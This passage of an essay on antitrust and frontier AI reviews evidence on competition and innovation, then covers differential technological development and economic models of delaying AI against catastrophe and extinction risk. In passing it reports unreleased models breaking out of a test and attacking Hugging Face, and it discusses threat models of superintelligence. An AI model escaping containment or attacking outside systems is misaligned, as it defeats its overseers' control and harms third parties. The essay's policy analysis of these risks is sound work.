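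A company that has fallen behind might earn $1m whether competition is gentle or fierce. Catching up would raise its profit to $10m under gentle competition but only $2m under fierce competition. Fierce competition therefore cuts its reward for innovating from $9m to $1m, so it may give up. In their model, fierce competition also increases the share of industries in which one company leads and the others trail. Together, these effects explain why the curve eventually turns down.

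Innovation can itself reduce competition, because a successful inventor can drive out rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that altered competition for other reasons, including the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and action by Britain's competition authority. The relationship between competition and innovation kept the same shape. They found the same shape again when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

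Frontier AI developers often answer one another's releases within weeks, so they look more like two evenly matched companies than a leader and a laggard. If so, rivalry probably makes them move faster. The subscribers suing them and the executives who want to slow down both seem to think so.

### What happened when enforcers intervened

The antitrust case against the Bell System gave economists something close to an experiment. Bell ran most of America's telephone service, made its own equipment, and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to separate the manufacturing business from the rest. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied on the company's behalf, and the case ended in 1956 with a milder consent decree. The decree required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked,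 and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents that Bell did not own. The similar patents came from the same year and technical class and had the same number of citations before 1949. Citations of the two groups followed the same trend until 1954, when Bell, to settle the case, offered to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. Citations of Bell's patents then rose above those of the other group, and over the first five years they were 17 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

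None of this growth occurred in telecommunications, the industry the case was about. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Bell's factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival that could use the patents for free had almost no customers. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase only in other industries.

The result is good evidence that antitrust enforcement can increase innovation, but weaker evidence that rivalry does. Bell did not compete in the industries where innovation rose, so pressure on Bell cannot explain the increase. Innovation rose there because outsiders gained access to useful technology. This fits Ahuja's view that an inventor's ability to innovate matters as much as the incentive.

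The government broke up Bell in 1984, separating the local telephone companies from the businesses that made equipment and carried long-distance calls. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell had not been active. They found that patents per year rose by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, though the number of its most important inventions did not fall. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches, filing patents in about 9 percent more of the narrow technical categories.

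Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that after the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, patenting in oil-related technology rose by about 15 percent compared with other fields. Standard Oil had controlled oil transport, and the Bell System had controlled local telephone lines, both of which competitors needed. These studies support opening up such bottlenecks, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when four similar labs become three.

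### Buying a rival to stop its research

The clearest evidence on acquisitions comes from the drug industry. In 2013 Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms and other serious conditions, bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and never developed it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) investigated how common this was.

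"Killer Acquisitions" tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies over about twenty-five years. An acquired project was 23.4 percent less likely to continue if the buyer already sold or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. The drop was concentrated among buyers that faced little competition or had many years left on their patents. Arrow would have predicted this, because those buyers had the most to lose.

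Cunningham and colleagues estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a rival project. The result held even when the target had only one drug, which suggests that buyers weren't just keeping a target's best projects and dropping the weak ones. Hiring the target's scientists also seems an unlikely motive, because only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the FTC, which is hard to explain if the buyers' motives were innocent.

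Other acquisitions that escape review may do similar damage. In CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Competition & Innovation* (2023), the economist Giovanni Morzenti argues that American mergers too small to require notification reduced innovation overall, because their efficiencies did not make up for the added market power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which companies innovated more after a multinational bought them.

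They also did not say that society as a whole was worse off. They thought the lost drugs hurt consumers, but the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new projects. It may also influence which projects they start, since a drug that threatens an incumbent is worth more to that incumbent.

This evidence justifies suspicion of a dominant company that controls a bottleneck or buys a close rival. But it does not show that adding a competitor always increases innovation, and that limit supports Muris's side of the argument over Genzyme.

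Most of these researchers counted patents or active projects, which measure the amount of innovation reasonably well but are less useful for judging whether it did any good. Gilbert and Melamed define innovation as a significantly new or improved product or process that someone has put into use, which would include harmful products such as leaded petrol.

### How little innovators keep

In perhaps the best-known estimate of who benefits from innovation, the economist William Nordhaus found that American innovators outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains from their work over the postwar period, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. They kept about 7 percent at first, and that share shrank over time. Nordhaus concluded that consumers got most of the benefit, chiefly through lower prices. A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005),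 added estimates for major industries and still found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

He used the dot-com boom to show how easily investors forget this. The "new economy" then made up about 5 percent of output. If its productivity growth had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year and entrepreneurs could have kept 90 percent of the gains, their companies would have been worth about $6 trillion more, which is close to the actual rise in the value of such companies between 1995 and 2000. But if entrepreneurs could keep only about 2 percent, future profits could not justify most of that rise, however useful the technology was to everyone else.

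Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the return to research in a different way in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They considered what would happen if the United States stopped all research and development for a year. The country would save about 2.7 percent of a year's national income, but it would miss a year's growth of about 1.8 percent, and income would stay that much lower in every later year. With future losses discounted at 5 percent a year, the total loss is 1.8 divided by 0.05, or 36 percent of a year's income. Each dollar of research therefore returns about $13.

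That figure assumes that research produces all growth in income per person and that inventions come into use without delay. Jones and Summers still found benefits several times the cost under more cautious assumptions. Their estimate is in effect the cost of pausing all research in the country for a year, and it does not measure the cost of pausing one technology.

An average can also mislead if the next dollar of research would do less good than the last one. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen addressed this in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. A company's research can help others that work on similar technology, because they learn from it, but it can hurt others that sell similar products by taking their customers. The economists were able to separate these effects because companies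 that work on similar technology are often not competitors.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that the gains from shared knowledge were much larger than the losses from business taken from rivals. An extra dollar of research returned about 55 percent a year to society, compared with about 21 percent to the company that spent it. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis in 2019 with data up to 2015 and estimated that the social return was about four times the private one.

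### Why this makes markets too slow on average

A company spends money on research, or on finishing a product early, only if it expects to earn that money back. It has little reason to count the benefits that go to customers or other inventors, so it will turn down many projects that society would want.

Suppose, for example, that lab A would earn an extra $1.0bn by releasing its new model six months early, with $0.4bn taken from lab B and $0.6bn from new business. Hurrying would cost A $1.2bn, and customers would gain $2.0bn beyond what they pay. A will wait, because it would lose $0.2bn by hurrying. For society, the $0.4bn only moves from one lab to the other, so early release would bring a gain of $0.6bn plus $2.0bn, less the $1.2bn cost, or $1.4bn that is lost if A waits.

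If companies generally ignore most of the good their innovations do, they will generally innovate too slowly even when they compete, and an agreement or merger that slows them further makes the problem worse. This is a strong argument for the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers. It is also the usual argument for public research grants and research tax credits.

### When a race goes too fast

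Competition can also make inventors spend too much and move too fast. Suppose a discovery is worth $100m, all of which goes to whoever makes it first. Each lab that joins the race spends $30m and has a 60 percent chance of success. The labs' chances are independent, and if several succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Labs in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected profit for each lab | Expected net gain to society |
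|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $30m | $30m |
| 2 | 84% | $12m | $24m |
| 3 | 93.6% | $1.2m | $3.6m |
| 4 | 97.4% | −$5.6m | −$22.6m |

Three labs will enter, since each can still expect a small profit, but society would do best with one. The second lab raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, which is worth $24m, but it costs $30m. It enters anyway because much of its expected prize would otherwise have gone to the first lab.

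Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) analyzes a version of this race in which firms choose how much to spend, and spending more tends to bring the discovery sooner. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the discovery still tends to arrive earlier because more firms are trying. In his model, competition can also draw in too many firms and too much spending, because each firm ignores how it reduces the others' chances of winning, so an earlier discovery may cost more than it is worth.

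Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in a 1971 article on the private and social value of information. A trader who learns the size of the harvest a day before everyone else can make a fortune, but this doesn't make the harvest any bigger. Races for patents or scientific credit can work the same way. A winner who finishes one day ahead may take the whole prize, although the world gets the discovery only one day sooner.

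These models are consistent with the evidence that markets are usually too slow. In the table, the winner keeps the discovery's full value, which Nordhaus found to be far from typical. Suppose the winner still earns $100m but society gains $400m. The third lab now adds $38.4m of expected benefit at a cost of $30m, and a fourth would add only $15.4m, so the three labs that the race attracts are the best number for society. If the winner's $100m were only 2.2 percent of the total benefit, five labs would be best, but the race would still attract only three.

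Whether a race is too fast therefore depends on how much the winner's prize differs from the discovery's value to everyone else. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that the benefits to others usually outweigh the business taken from rivals. But if a discovery would do more harm than good, it would be better for no lab to pursue it, and the prize will still attract several.

### Faster, and worse

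The claim that faster innovation benefits consumers is most convincing when they get the same product sooner. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that a race can also change the product. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that takes longer risks losing the race.

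Structural biology suits this question unusually well because scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of quality. These include how finely the structure resolves detail and how well the model fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract, then compared projects of high and low potential.

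The most promising proteins attracted more competing teams, which finished those structures faster but at lower quality. Most people would want the important structures to be of higher quality, since other researchers rely on them most heavily.

To check whether important proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose job was to determine large numbers of structures and who cared less about publishing first. The link between a protein's potential and poor quality was much weaker in those groups, which suggests that the race caused a good part of the link.

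Unlike university scientists, firms have customers who can punish poor quality. A carmaker that rushes out bad brakes will lose sales, while a biologist who publishes a structure first gets the credit even if the work is mediocre. But customers can punish only the faults they notice and care about, and they have little reason to reject a product because its faults hurt someone else.

### The wrong things, invented quickly

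Companies also choose what to invent, and competition can distort that choice. *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, models firms choosing between research projects. Firms may rush towards an easy project because a rival might finish it first, and neglect a harder one that would be worth more. Bigger rewards for all inventions would not reliably solve this, because they also make the easy project more attractive.

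Daron Acemoglu argued more broadly in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that companies develop what is profitable, even when another technology would do people more good. A manufacturer choosing between a dirty engine and a clean one, for example, has no commercial reason to count the harm from pollution. A country can therefore spend too little on research overall and still spend too much on a particular kind. Acemoglu combined estimates from several studies and concluded that such distortions could be large in energy, health care and industrial automation. His figures are rough, but his argument does not depend on exact ones.

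In *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation* (2022), competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke go further, calling an innovation toxic if it extracts or destroys value instead of creating it. Their examples come largely from companies that earn money from advertising and so have reason to get better at tracking people and influencing their behaviour. More competition may not help if these companies are competing to track and influence people, because their paying customers are advertisers, not the people they track.

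Daniel Hanley similarly argues in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle that innovation is not a universal good. He says some new business methods help companies coerce suppliers, invade privacy or exploit workers. He wants enforcers to use antitrust law to steer competition towards innovations that benefit society. To do that, they would have to decide which innovations those are.

In the same issue, Daniel Spulber proposes measuring the effect of an observed technological change on people's welfare, which he calls the innovative delta. In a merger case, a positive figure could support the companies' defence and a negative one could indicate harm. The measure therefore allows for the possibility that an innovation leaves people worse off. But an agency can observe a technological change only after it has happened, and by then a dangerous product may already have caused harm.

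The category of toxic innovation is easy to abuse. A taxi company might call a ride-hailing app toxic, and the steel companies in *Allied Tube* said much the same of plastic pipe. Ezrachi and Stucke are right that some innovations make people worse off, but competitors are poor judges of which ones do.

### What an average can justify

Suppose an enforcer faces 100 innovations and can't tell them apart. Ninety-five would each bring society $10m, and five would each cost it $50m. Together they are worth $950m less $250m, or $700m. An enforcer who protects them all does far better than one who is suspicious of them all. This is a good reason for a default rule in favour of innovation.

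On the same figures, society would be $250m better off if the enforcer could identify the five harmful innovations and stop defending them. Whether she should try depends on how much the investigation would cost and how often she would block a good product by mistake. The average net benefit of $7m per innovation is not enough to decide this, and it is not evidence that a particular innovation is one of the ninety-five beneficial ones.

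Early release by lab A was worth $1.4bn to society when only the labs and their customers were affected. If it also let criminals do $2bn of damage to hospitals, society would be $0.6bn worse off. The studies of social returns can't show which of these situations lab A is in, because they average over thousands of companies and many kinds of research. Studies based on productivity or national income also leave out many harms that nobody pays for, such as damage to health from dirty air.

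Rare disasters could make the default rule wrong on average as well. If one of the five harmful innovations cost $1bn instead of $50m, the whole set of 100 would lose $250m. Data on earlier innovations might show no sign of this risk if nothing so harmful had happened before. Some economists have therefore built growth models that include a risk of catastrophe, and in those models the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal.

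## Differential technological development: the order in which technologies arrive

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, because somebody would build it anyway. He thought people had more control over how quickly each technology develops, and so perhaps over which one arrives first. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous, and called this differential technological development.

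In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to bring forward vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. If a vaccine arrives before the weapon, people don't have to live with the weapon while they wait for the vaccine, so it does much less harm even though somebody still builds it.

Antitrust enforcers treat innovation as a single quantity and assume that more of it, sooner, is better. Bostrom ranks technologies by their effect on risk and cares about the order in which they arrive. He and the enforcers would often agree. For example, both would object to the carmakers' alleged delay of smog controls, a protective technology. But they would disagree about delaying lab A's model, which can find flaws in hospital software. An enforcer would count a six-month delay as a loss, while Bostrom would want to know whether the software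 suppliers could finish their patches in that time. If all research slowed equally, the enforcer would see great harm, but Bostrom would see little benefit because technologies would still arrive in the same order.

In the same paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies most worth promoting, so differential technological development did not begin as an argument for slowing AI. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats, for instance by speeding up the development of defences against destructive nanotechnology. He gave the dangers of superintelligence far more attention in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where many later writers on the subject found the idea of differential technological development.

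### Seat belts, solar panels and codes

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues apply the idea to policy, advising governments and research funders to look for three kinds of technology that reduce risk: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in his chapter *Differential Technology Development: Speeding up to slow down disasters?*. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal power station. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, leaves the danger in place but limits the damage. A substitute technology, such as solar power, does the same job with less risk.

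A protective technology helps only if people use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

Solar power is a more encouraging example. Its supporters kept paying for research while solar power was far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings would cut the price by almost nine-tenths. Sandberg considers solar power a better guide than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Those projects probably saved a decade or more, but they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and depended on rivalry with an enemy.

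He also describes the current effort to prepare for quantum computers, which could eventually break nearly all the encryption now in use. Because the threat is foreseeable, Google, the US National Security Agency and others are working on new encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, and they hope to have it in place before a fully developed one is built. They can succeed without anyone slowing down work on quantum computers.

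Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because researchers fight cuts to their funding but welcome new money. Another of his reasons is that when many groups decide independently, one group's mistake is enough for a harmful technology to be developed. Suppose ten labs each decide whether such a technology is safe to develop, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps when the technology is protective. If ten funders each have only a 30 percent chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will pay for it.

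### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), his reply to a manifesto for faster technology by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but worried about a few dangers, chiefly superintelligent AI. He called his approach d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. He wanted people to build things that are more useful for defence than for attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

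In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines that in 2042 there is an outbreak of a virus that might once have been five times worse than Covid. Pocket air testers can detect it a day after scientists publish its genetic sequence, and most buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The disease is gone in two months.

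Buterin opposes a general slowdown of technology because delay does great harm and whoever cheats gets ahead. But in 2025 he responded to what he considered the best criticism of his first essay. The criticism was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technology.

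His first choice is to make users and suppliers of AI liable for the damage it causes. He would perhaps also hold the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, which would give hospitals and power companies a strong reason to secure their systems. Liability might also discourage some useful work. In a 2024 paper on the best rate of AI adoption, the economist Joshua Gans cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

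Although Buterin is enthusiastic about technological acceleration, if liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to slow AI down by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He suggests that industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week.

### When a delay is worth its cost

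Suppose a new AI model would be worth $20bn a month to its users, so that a six-month delay would cost them $120bn. Until engineers finish a defence, the model could also help someone cause a catastrophe costing $10tn. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1.2 percentage points ($120bn divided by $10tn).

Suppose also that the defence will be ready twelve months after the model's planned release, and that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.3 percent in each month without it. Over twelve months, the risk is 1 − 0.997¹², or about 3.5 percent. Over six months, it is about 1.8 percent.

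| | Months without the defence | Probability of catastrophe | Expected damage | Cost to users of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 3.5% | $354bn | none | $354bn |
| Model six months later, defence on time | 6 | 1.8% | $179bn | $120bn | $299bn |
| Model and defence both six months later | 12 | 3.5% | $354bn | $120bn | $474bn |
| Defence six months sooner, model on time | 6 | 1.8% | $179bn | none | $179bn, plus the cost of hurrying |

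Delaying only the model reduces expected damage by $175bn and costs users $120bn, a net gain to society of $55bn. If the defence is also six months late, users still lose $120bn and the expected damage does not fall. Finishing the defence early brings the same $175bn benefit without making users wait. Doing so is worthwhile if it costs less than $175bn, and better than delaying the model if it costs less than $120bn.

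Even a small slip in the defence can undo the case for delay. If the defence slips by two months while the model waits for six, the gap is eight months, the benefit falls to about $117bn, and the delay is no longer worthwhile. People campaigning for a pause should therefore care at least as much about what people do during it as about how long it lasts.

The monthly risk matters just as much. At 0.1 percent a month, the six-month delay would prevent only about $60bn of expected damage, half of what it costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point: existing safeguards may be adequate even if capabilities change faster than people can respond. Restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a model back until the controls are ready. Supporters of a delay need to show that the months without a defence are dangerous, not just that they will occur.

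### How much risk is growth worth?

A figure of $10tn makes sense for a disaster from which people recover. Extinction is harder to value in dollars, so some economists instead weigh the chance of survival against how much better life could become.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to Markus Academy's summary of a 2023 talk, a planner in his simple model chooses how intensively to use AI, which Jones suggests thinking of as a number of years. More use makes people richer but extinction more likely. The planner chooses the number of years that maximizes the probability of survival multiplied by how good life would be for the survivors.

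Suppose life at today's income has a score of 6, and each year of AI use raises income by about 10 percent, which adds 0.1 to the score, but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. After 40 years, life would score 10 and the chance of having survived would be 67 percent, for an expected score of 6.7. That is better than 6, and better than the planner could get by stopping after 20 years or after 60, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

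This result depends on each 10 percent rise in income being worth as much as the last. If each rise is instead worth less than the last, and even unlimited wealth could raise the score only to 7, then no benefit from AI could justify a risk of extinction greater than one in seven. With the same growth and the same annual risk, the planner would stop after four or five years, having accepted a total risk of about 4 percent. People who disagree about this sort of gamble may therefore agree about AI and disagree only about how much better life can get for someone who is already rich.

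The planner in this model can't build a defence first, because AI's growth and danger are inseparable. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, written for non-economists, lets the planner pause before using AI. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had caused him to miss some cases in which a pause was worthwhile. Jones later examined spending on AI safety in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). For comparison, he used what the United States in effect spent to save lives during the Covid pandemic.

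Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study risks short of extinction. In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful, and society learns more about the harm over time. They find that industries should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, industries should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

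Faster progress in AI can be a reason to adopt it later. For example, a bank can install an AI system now, or wait a year to find out whether it is safe. Installing it now would earn an extra $1m, but there is a 10 percent chance that the system is harmful, and the bank can't easily remove it. If AI improves slowly, a harmful system would do $5m of damage over the following years, so the expected cost of installing it now is $0.5m and the bank should go ahead. If AI improves quickly, the damage would be $50m and the expected cost $5m, so the bank should wait. It can still get most of the benefits later if the system proves safe.

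Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly when others suffer part of the damage. A rule that treats every industry alike would help but generally not be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy in their early results combined a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular industries.

Their argument assumes that people learn about the danger while they wait. Gans questions this. If harms show up only when people use the technology, society learns very little by waiting, and a cautious regulator might prefer early use in places where it could easily reverse the decision. Each assumption seems right for some risks. Researchers can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology before its release, but they could hardly have learned how social media affects teenagers before teenagers used it.

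### Getting through the dangerous years faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025) reach a conclusion closer to antitrust's presumption in favor of faster innovation. They object to models that treat technological stagnation as perfectly safe. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a world that stopped inventing would face the risk they pose indefinitely.

Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage that would last 50 years at the present pace, with a 0.2 percent risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 9.5 percent. If all technology developed twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 4.9 percent. Richer people are also willing to give up more income for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as a society grows richer, as some kinds of pollution have. Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner.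 Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

In the 2024 version of the paper, they accepted that acceleration could raise the total risk if policy failed badly enough or if the acceleration was dangerous enough in itself. Some risk comes from trying new things rather than from living with old ones over time. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, they explain that doing dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged if each experiment is as dangerous as before. But if ten experiments in one year are riskier than the same ten spread over a decade, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next, faster growth makes a catastrophe more likely.

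Their result also assumes what they call a sector-neutral acceleration, in which every kind of technology speeds up together. The result is a good argument against slowing everything down, which Bostrom's idea never required, but it is less informative about a boom in one technology. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that society could also spend a larger share of its resources on safety while growing at the same rate. This would reduce the danger at each stage, whereas faster growth only shortens the time spent at each stage.

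AI may not speed up everything equally. Developers increasingly use AI for AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that this may accelerate capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure. Human institutions may not speed up at all, and officials who fall behind may respond with hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

### Technologies that attack and defend

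Many technologies are both dangerous and protective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a tool for finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Developing it for defence may accelerate attacks, sometimes in ways nobody predicted. Bostrom recognised this problem in 2002. He called such developments neutral for security if they helped both sides equally, except when the work was done by countries "we identify as responsible".

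The exception suggests a solution, which is to control who gets a technology first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have. Depending on the danger, a developer could promote wide access, manage access, or deny it to everyone except approved defenders. If lab A gave its model to the hospitals' software suppliers six months before anyone else, other customers would still have to wait, but the suppliers could use the model in the meantime to find and patch the flaws that criminals would later look for.

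Early access helps only if the defenders can act on what they learn. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that critical systems may go unpatched for years or even decades, because they must run without interruption or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. In biology, developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a new pathogen. A six-month lead would be valuable to a supplier that can send out a patch overnight, but nearly useless to a hospital whose scanner runs on software that nobody maintains.

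*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason for pessimism about relying on defence. If powerful AI eventually reaches terrorists, defences have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. That is a very demanding requirement for a complete solution, but much less of an objection to building a particular defence, since a world that can stop engineered viruses is safer even if it can't stop everything else.

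### Safety work that needs the dangerous model

Some safety researchers need to study the most capable models. A method that reliably controls today's AI may fail on a more capable successor, and nobody can be sure until that successor exists. If work on the model stops for six months, work on the defence against it may stop too. In the example above, the delay was useless if the defence slipped by even two months.

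One way round this is to build the model on schedule but delay its release, so that researchers can study the actual system before it is released. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours something similar under many of his assumptions. Marginal Revolution's post on the paper quotes the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before using it fully.

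This works well if the danger comes mainly from customers, but less well if the model can do harm before its release, as happened when unreleased models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Safety researchers may also gain less from each new model than everyone else does. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many teams, and benefits more from extra computing power, than work on safe AI.

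### Developers who do not wait

A careful developer that delays may let a careless one go first. Suppose the leading lab waits six months, but after three months a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The world then spends nine months without a defence against the new model, instead of twelve. If the weaker safeguards raise the monthly risk from 0.3 to 0.4 percent, the total risk is about 3.5 percent, the same as without the delay. Users have also lost three months of the new model, worth $60bn.

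History partly supports this worry. Sandberg reviewed attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to human cloning, and found that none worked completely. They worked best when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when there was little demand for it, or when one authority could set and enforce the rule.

Frontier AI is a mixed case. Its data centres are enormous and cost billions of dollars, so inspectors would have little trouble finding them. But demand is intense, and several companies and at least two governments would have to cooperate. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible.

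A delay also has to achieve less than a ban, because it only needs to keep most developers from reaching a particular capability until the defence is ready, rather than stop all of them forever. Six months of imperfect restraint could be enough for a software patch, but it would not be enough for a general method of controlling superintelligent AI, which nobody knows how to produce on a schedule.

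### The people who die waiting

The $120bn in the example includes only users' losses. Around 60 million people die every year, and some of them might live if AI brought new medicines sooner. Suppose the delayed model would have prevented one death in a thousand, or 30,000 deaths over six months. If each life is worth $5m, the delay costs another $150bn, which turns the $55bn gain into a $95bn loss.

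Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of this argument in his 2026 paper. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary ageing and disease. Two writers claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark).

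In his simplest model, superintelligence either kills people or lets them live for about 1,400 years. Someone who otherwise expects 40 more years should accept even a 97 percent chance of death, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. His fuller models include progress on safety and give less weight to distant years, but accepting a high risk of catastrophe is still often the better choice in them. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

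The arithmetic is correct, but I doubt many people would accept what it implies. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity tomorrow so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years. It also counts only people alive now. In his forum post introducing the paper, Bostrom says he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity's future, and that other important factors would affect an overall judgement. Someone who cares whether there will be any grandchildren would accept much less risk than his models suggest.

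Even so, he is right that delay has drawbacks, and supporters of a pause sometimes write as if it had none. They can reduce these drawbacks by keeping the delay as narrow as possible. For example, a lab can hold back a model's ability to attack computer networks without holding back its ability to design drugs, provided it can separate the two.

### Choosing without a reliable forecast

To put technologies in a safer order, somebody has to know which ones are dangerous, and experts have often been wrong. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to keep surfaces from reflecting radar. Military censors saw no value in his work and let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation to help design a stealth bomber.

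Sandberg admits that both stories count against him, but argues that some forecasts are much easier. Before anybody had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Biologists don't need to forecast much to see the danger in making a virus more contagious. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does.

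He says the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are complex and hard to predict. Frontier AI is about as general as a technology can be, so any attempt to classify all of it as dangerous or protective will probably be wrong. A narrower judgement is more realistic. For example, a lab can test whether its model can break into hospital software, ask the suppliers how long a patch would take, and decide whether the patch is worth waiting for.

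## Arguments for counting slower frontier AI development as a benefit

If labs A and B agree to hold back their models until hospitals have patched their software, and a customer sues, the labs' lawyers have to persuade a judge that the delay is good for the people who wanted to buy the models.

Companies defending an agreement to delay a frontier AI model can answer the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers in three ways. They can ask the judge to drop it, arguing that AI is too dangerous for the usual assumptions. They can rebut it with evidence that releasing the model now would leave consumers worse off. Or they can accept it and show that the agreement brings consumers more or better innovation, even though one model arrives late.

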